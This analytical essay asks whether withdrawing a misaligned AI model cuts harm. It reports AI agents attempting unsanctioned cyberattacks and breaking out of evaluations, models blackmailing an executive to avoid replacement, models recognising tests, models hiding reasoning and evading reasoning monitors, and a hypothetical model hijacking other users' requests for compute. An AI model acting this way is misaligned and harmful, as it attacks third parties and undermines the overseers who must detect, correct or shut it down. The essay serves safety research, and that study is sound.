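Astra would have attempted about 292 attacks in 1,000 such exercises. After the withdrawal, Sol would take on 900 of those exercises and attempt about 57 attacks, a cut of 81 per cent.

In November AISI published results for eight models from two companies. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran each model two to five times through 100 scenarios of the same kind. The table shows what would happen if 90 per cent of Astra's users all moved to one of the other models.

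| Substitute | Runs with an attempted attack | *r* compared with Astra (32%) | Change in faulty use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 1.9 | Up 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 0.25 | Down 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 0.22 | Down 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 0.03 | Down 97% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.01 | Down 99% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0 | Down 100% |

Most of Astra's customers couldn't have moved to Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations. But if a fifth of those who switched had moved to it and the rest to Sol, the substitutes' average rate would have been 17.6 per cent, and the cut would have shrunk from 80 per cent to about 50 per cent.

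### Why these figures may mislead

The users with the hardest tasks may not accept a safer substitute. AISI later tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A security team that needs Astra's level of skill would look for an equally capable model instead of switching to Sol, and the replacement might have just as high a fault rate.

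Lower fault rates may also come partly from lower ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. In the other models, it was mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore not hold where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate of 8 per cent is probably too low.

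AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber classifiers off, but ordinary customers use the models with the classifiers on. If Astra's classifiers stopped 90 per cent of attacks and Sol's stopped half, both invented figures, Astra would complete 2.9 per cent and Sol 3.2 per cent. This would raise $r$ to 1.08 and reduce the cut from 81 per cent to 3 per cent. The formula requires completion rates measured with each company's safeguards on, which nobody has published.

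The models often noticed something odd about their surroundings. Astra's reasoning described its results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. Astra may have attacked more freely because it took its targets to be imaginary, which would make it look worse than it is. The newer Claude models may look better than they are, because their reasoning often recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct, and this may have led them to behave well.

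OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking, and the company says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives OpenAI's figures for one comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. At those rates, moving 900 of 1,000 tasks from Astra to Sol would create 432 violations where there had been none.

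Both results could be right, because $r$ depends on the task. AISI used long exercises, based on real incidents, in which the permitted methods had already failed. Its result seems the better guide to that situation, but we can infer little from it about routine bug fixing. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

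A small sample with no attacks also can't rule out a low attack rate. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. At that rate, a model that handles millions of tasks could attempt tens of thousands of attacks.

A milder correction did about as well in the tests as withdrawal would have. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra misbehaved most and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempted attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, a cut of 84 per cent. Customers could keep the model, but four attempted attacks despite an explicit instruction are still a concern.

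### Do models from different companies share faults?

The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model worked for a fictional firm and could read and send email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

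If Claude Opus 4 were withdrawn, $r$ would therefore be between 0.82 and 1 for these four substitutes. If 90 per cent of its use moved to them, blackmail would fall by only 10 to 26 per cent. Other models did much better. OpenAI's o4-mini blackmailed the executive in 1 per cent of runs, in a version of the scenario that the researchers had adapted because the model misunderstood the original. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The study is good evidence that several companies had trained models with the same weakness, but it provides little evidence of how often the weakness would matter.

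AISI's November investigation offers a possible explanation for shared faults. It followed a real incident in which Mythos 5, during a test, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and described the stranger as a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the stranger was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it said when asked directly that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

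Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments all supported carrying on with the task. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was a machine, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The gap between what the models said and what they did was smaller when the question was only whether the man was real.

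They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks, even when a model finishes them by reasoning its way to a false conclusion. If so, any company that trains models this way could produce the same fault without copying another company. This is still a hypothesis, because they had little information about how the companies train their models.

Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors matched more often among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

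This makes shared faults more plausible in general, but a wrong answer in an exam is very different from an attack on a stranger. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models in particular look more alike than they are.

Faults could also spread through distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. In a test with a misaligned teacher, the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent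 of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary students.

The hidden transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or very similar ones. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change to the base model's weights that produced the teacher, and let $J$ describe how the base model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\alpha$, towards matching the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by

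$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The product can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. The calculation fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the same change then has different effects in each.

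A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers therefore probably wouldn't pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, though its model could still learn any bad behaviour visible in the answers. The risk of inheriting hidden traits is greater when a company builds a replacement from the same base as the model it withdrew.

In practice, replacements from the same company vary in how much they improve on the old model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If that holds for unsanctioned attacks, $r$ is about 1 and replacing GPT-6 Astra with its successor would achieve little. By contrast, the attack rate of Anthropic's models fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

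On this evidence, different companies' models tend to have similar kinds of fault, but at very different rates. Six of the eight models AISI tested attempted at least one attack, at rates ranging from 0.3 to 60 per cent. Withdrawing the worst model could therefore prevent a lot of harm, provided somebody has tested the likely substitutes for the same behaviour.

### The breaches of 2026

Agents built by four companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The table is based on reports by KTVU and Help Net Security, and on an AISI incident report that Willison quotes.

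| Developer | What its agents did | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face | July |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during evaluations | 30 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during AISI tests, without success | 4 August |
| Meta | Broke into another company during outside testing | 5 August |
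| Google | Broke into three companies during a test in May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files | September |

The breaches confirm that the problem isn't limited to one company, but they can't show whose models are worse. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and Google disclosed its own after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company that ran fewer tests, or examined them less carefully, would have less to report.

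The AISI incident comes closest to a fair comparison. It involved 122 attempts at two exercises, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The ratio of Sol's actions to Mythos 5's is 0.12, the same as in AISI's later simulations, where Sol attacked in 7 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 60 per cent. The match is probably partly luck, because the 19 actions came from a few connected episodes and the number of attempts each model made is unclear.

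Some of the shared cause lay outside the models. The testers had told them to hack something, and in the Anthropic and Meta cases a setup mistake had left the exercise connected to the internet. Fixing the setup would prevent a repeat without withdrawing anything, but it would not correct a model that attacks strangers whenever it can, and that model's customers will make setup mistakes too.

### When one fault puts every similar model in doubt

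O'Brien and colleagues' *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical misaligned model, Model D, which has internet access and has been on public sale for a week. A user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, it starts replacing other customers' requests with pieces of the drug project, so that other copies of the model do the work. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of all answers are unrelated to the customer's request, and an hour later the share has risen to 30 per cent.

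Only about a tenth of those answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, since software handles the rest. If the company's alarm counts complaints as a share of all answers, the rate would be 1.5 per cent at first and 3 per cent an hour later, which is enough to trigger the alarm. The alarm cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers, who keep getting strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service, and it shuts the model down completely.

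The team discovers only afterwards that the hacker was Model D. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, the company responds by cancelling planned training runs for the model and refusing to bring back earlier models until it has tested them for the same tendency. It also asks other developers to deny internet access to existing models trained with more than 70 per cent of the computing power used for Model D, and not to release new models above that level. These limits would last until researchers had designed a suitable test, which all the leading developers would help pay for.

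The company asks for this because it doesn't know $r$. Suppose there's an even chance that the substitutes are free of the fault or have it just as badly. If 90 per cent of use moves to them, withdrawing Model D alone would remove all of the faulty behaviour in the first case and a tenth of it in the second, an average of 55 per cent. Only a test can show which case is true. Restricting similar models in the meantime prevents customers from moving to an equally dangerous one.

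The 70 per cent rule is quick to apply, but it selects models by size rather than by whether they misbehave. Applied to GPT-5, it would leave out Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well after far less training. It would also cover large models that don't have the fault. AISI's results suggest that, where a test already exists, it would be better to restrict the models that fail it. Opus 5.5 would then stay on sale and Mythos 5 wouldn't, although a model that recognises the test could pass despite having the fault.

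### When only customers lose access

A company can withdraw a model from customers and carry on using it to write code, run experiments and train the next model. If a share $i$ of the model's work is internal and continues, the total cut in faulty use is

$$(1 - i)(1 - dr)$$

When a fifth of the work is internal, the 81 per cent cut in the Astra example drops to about 64 per cent. Even if every substitute were free of the fault, the cut couldn't exceed 80 per cent.

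Counting tasks probably understates the problem. A company's own agents may have access to its source code, its computing clusters and perhaps its model weights, and staff sometimes run them without the safeguards that customers get. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so taking a model off the market wouldn't have stopped them. In August, investigators from the evaluation group METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

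IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies were struggling to control unreleased models. Some of these models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests. Outsiders can't check most of this, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

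Ending all internal use would also have a drawback, because researchers need to run a faulty model to find out what is wrong with it. AISI investigated Mythos 5 in hundreds of simulated runs without internet access, which would have been impossible if the model had been destroyed after the July incident. A sensible internal withdrawal would therefore end the model's ordinary work and keep an isolated copy for study.

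### Would a recall come too late?

The formula assumes that somebody can still switch the model off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that this won't be true of a sufficiently capable misaligned system, because it could kill everyone or at least make sure that nobody could stop it. He calls the first time people run a system at that level the "first critical try", and says alignment has to work on that try because nobody will be able to correct a failure.

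In his view, testing weaker systems doesn't solve the problem, because methods that make a weak system behave may fail once it is capable enough to see new options and to understand that people are watching it. Stopping only the leading company wouldn't help much either, because he expected that several others could build something equally dangerous within a couple of years.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get the first critical try right, but he thinks they can learn much from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can study small versions of the same failures and see where their tools for understanding models fall short. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. Nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system, since a model with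 an unexplained fault may still be very useful.

The case for gradual deployment relies on the same hope. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from each one. Suppose each generation has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a particular fault while people can still withdraw the model. If the chances are independent, five generations will reveal it with probability

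$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that the results are independent. If a system misbehaves only once it can win, all the weaker generations will pass for the same reason, so five clean results provide little more evidence than one.

The events of 2026 support Christiano's view that weaker systems can reveal faults. Agents attacked real organisations without causing a global catastrophe, and people discovered the attacks and could study the transcripts. Within two months of its own incident, AISI had used what it learned to build a test with 100 scenarios. Anthropic's newer models then did far better on that test than Mythos 5.

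It's less clear whether anyone can confirm a repair. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer Claude models are better aligned or just better at recognising a test. OpenAI's rates rose over three releases, from 0 to 6 to 29 per cent, and Astra went on sale after the Hugging Face breach. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Yudkowsky's argument would apply under these conditions, although none of these models is close to being able to stop people from permanently switching it off.

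Much of the disagreement is therefore about detection. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that a dangerous fault can stay hidden, or survive an apparent repair, until people can no longer control the system. Christiano's requires that the faults people find early resemble the ones that matter later. Both conclusions also depend on how fast capabilities grow, since a sudden jump could put a system beyond control between one round of tests and the next.

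More people will encounter a fault if several companies' models share it, so somebody is likely to notice it early, and one company's discovery can warn the rest. This supports Christiano's side. But every company must then act to correct the fault, and one that ignores the warning could be enough for disaster. The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose would make it possible to stop them all at once.

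### Would the developer switch it off?

Early detection helps only if the company acts on it. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that it would. He imagines a company that relies on many copies of a model for its own research and catches one of them trying to escape. Some staff want to shut the model down. Others answer that this was a single event among an enormous number of tasks, that the model may have been acting out something from its training data, and that less careful rivals will overtake them if they stop. Shlegeris thinks the company might well keep using the model. He therefore wants companies to develop ways of working safely with a model even when they suspect it is misaligned.

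OpenAI's record in 2026 partly fits this worry. According to Socket, the system card published with GPT-6 Astra described outside tests in which the model had attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI released the model anyway, with classifiers designed to block such behaviour. A few weeks later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model had no customers. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to give up a model that most of its research depends on.

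The sceptics in Shlegeris's story would also have an excuse in the model's own reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated, and a manager who wanted to keep the model could repeat that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such an attack as important evidence of misalignment, because the model made the same claim about a real person.

Agreeing on the response in advance would leave less room for this kind of argument. In the Model D case, the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep when the security team reaches its conclusion. The team leader checks the company's emergency plan, which lets her shut the model down without waking either of them.
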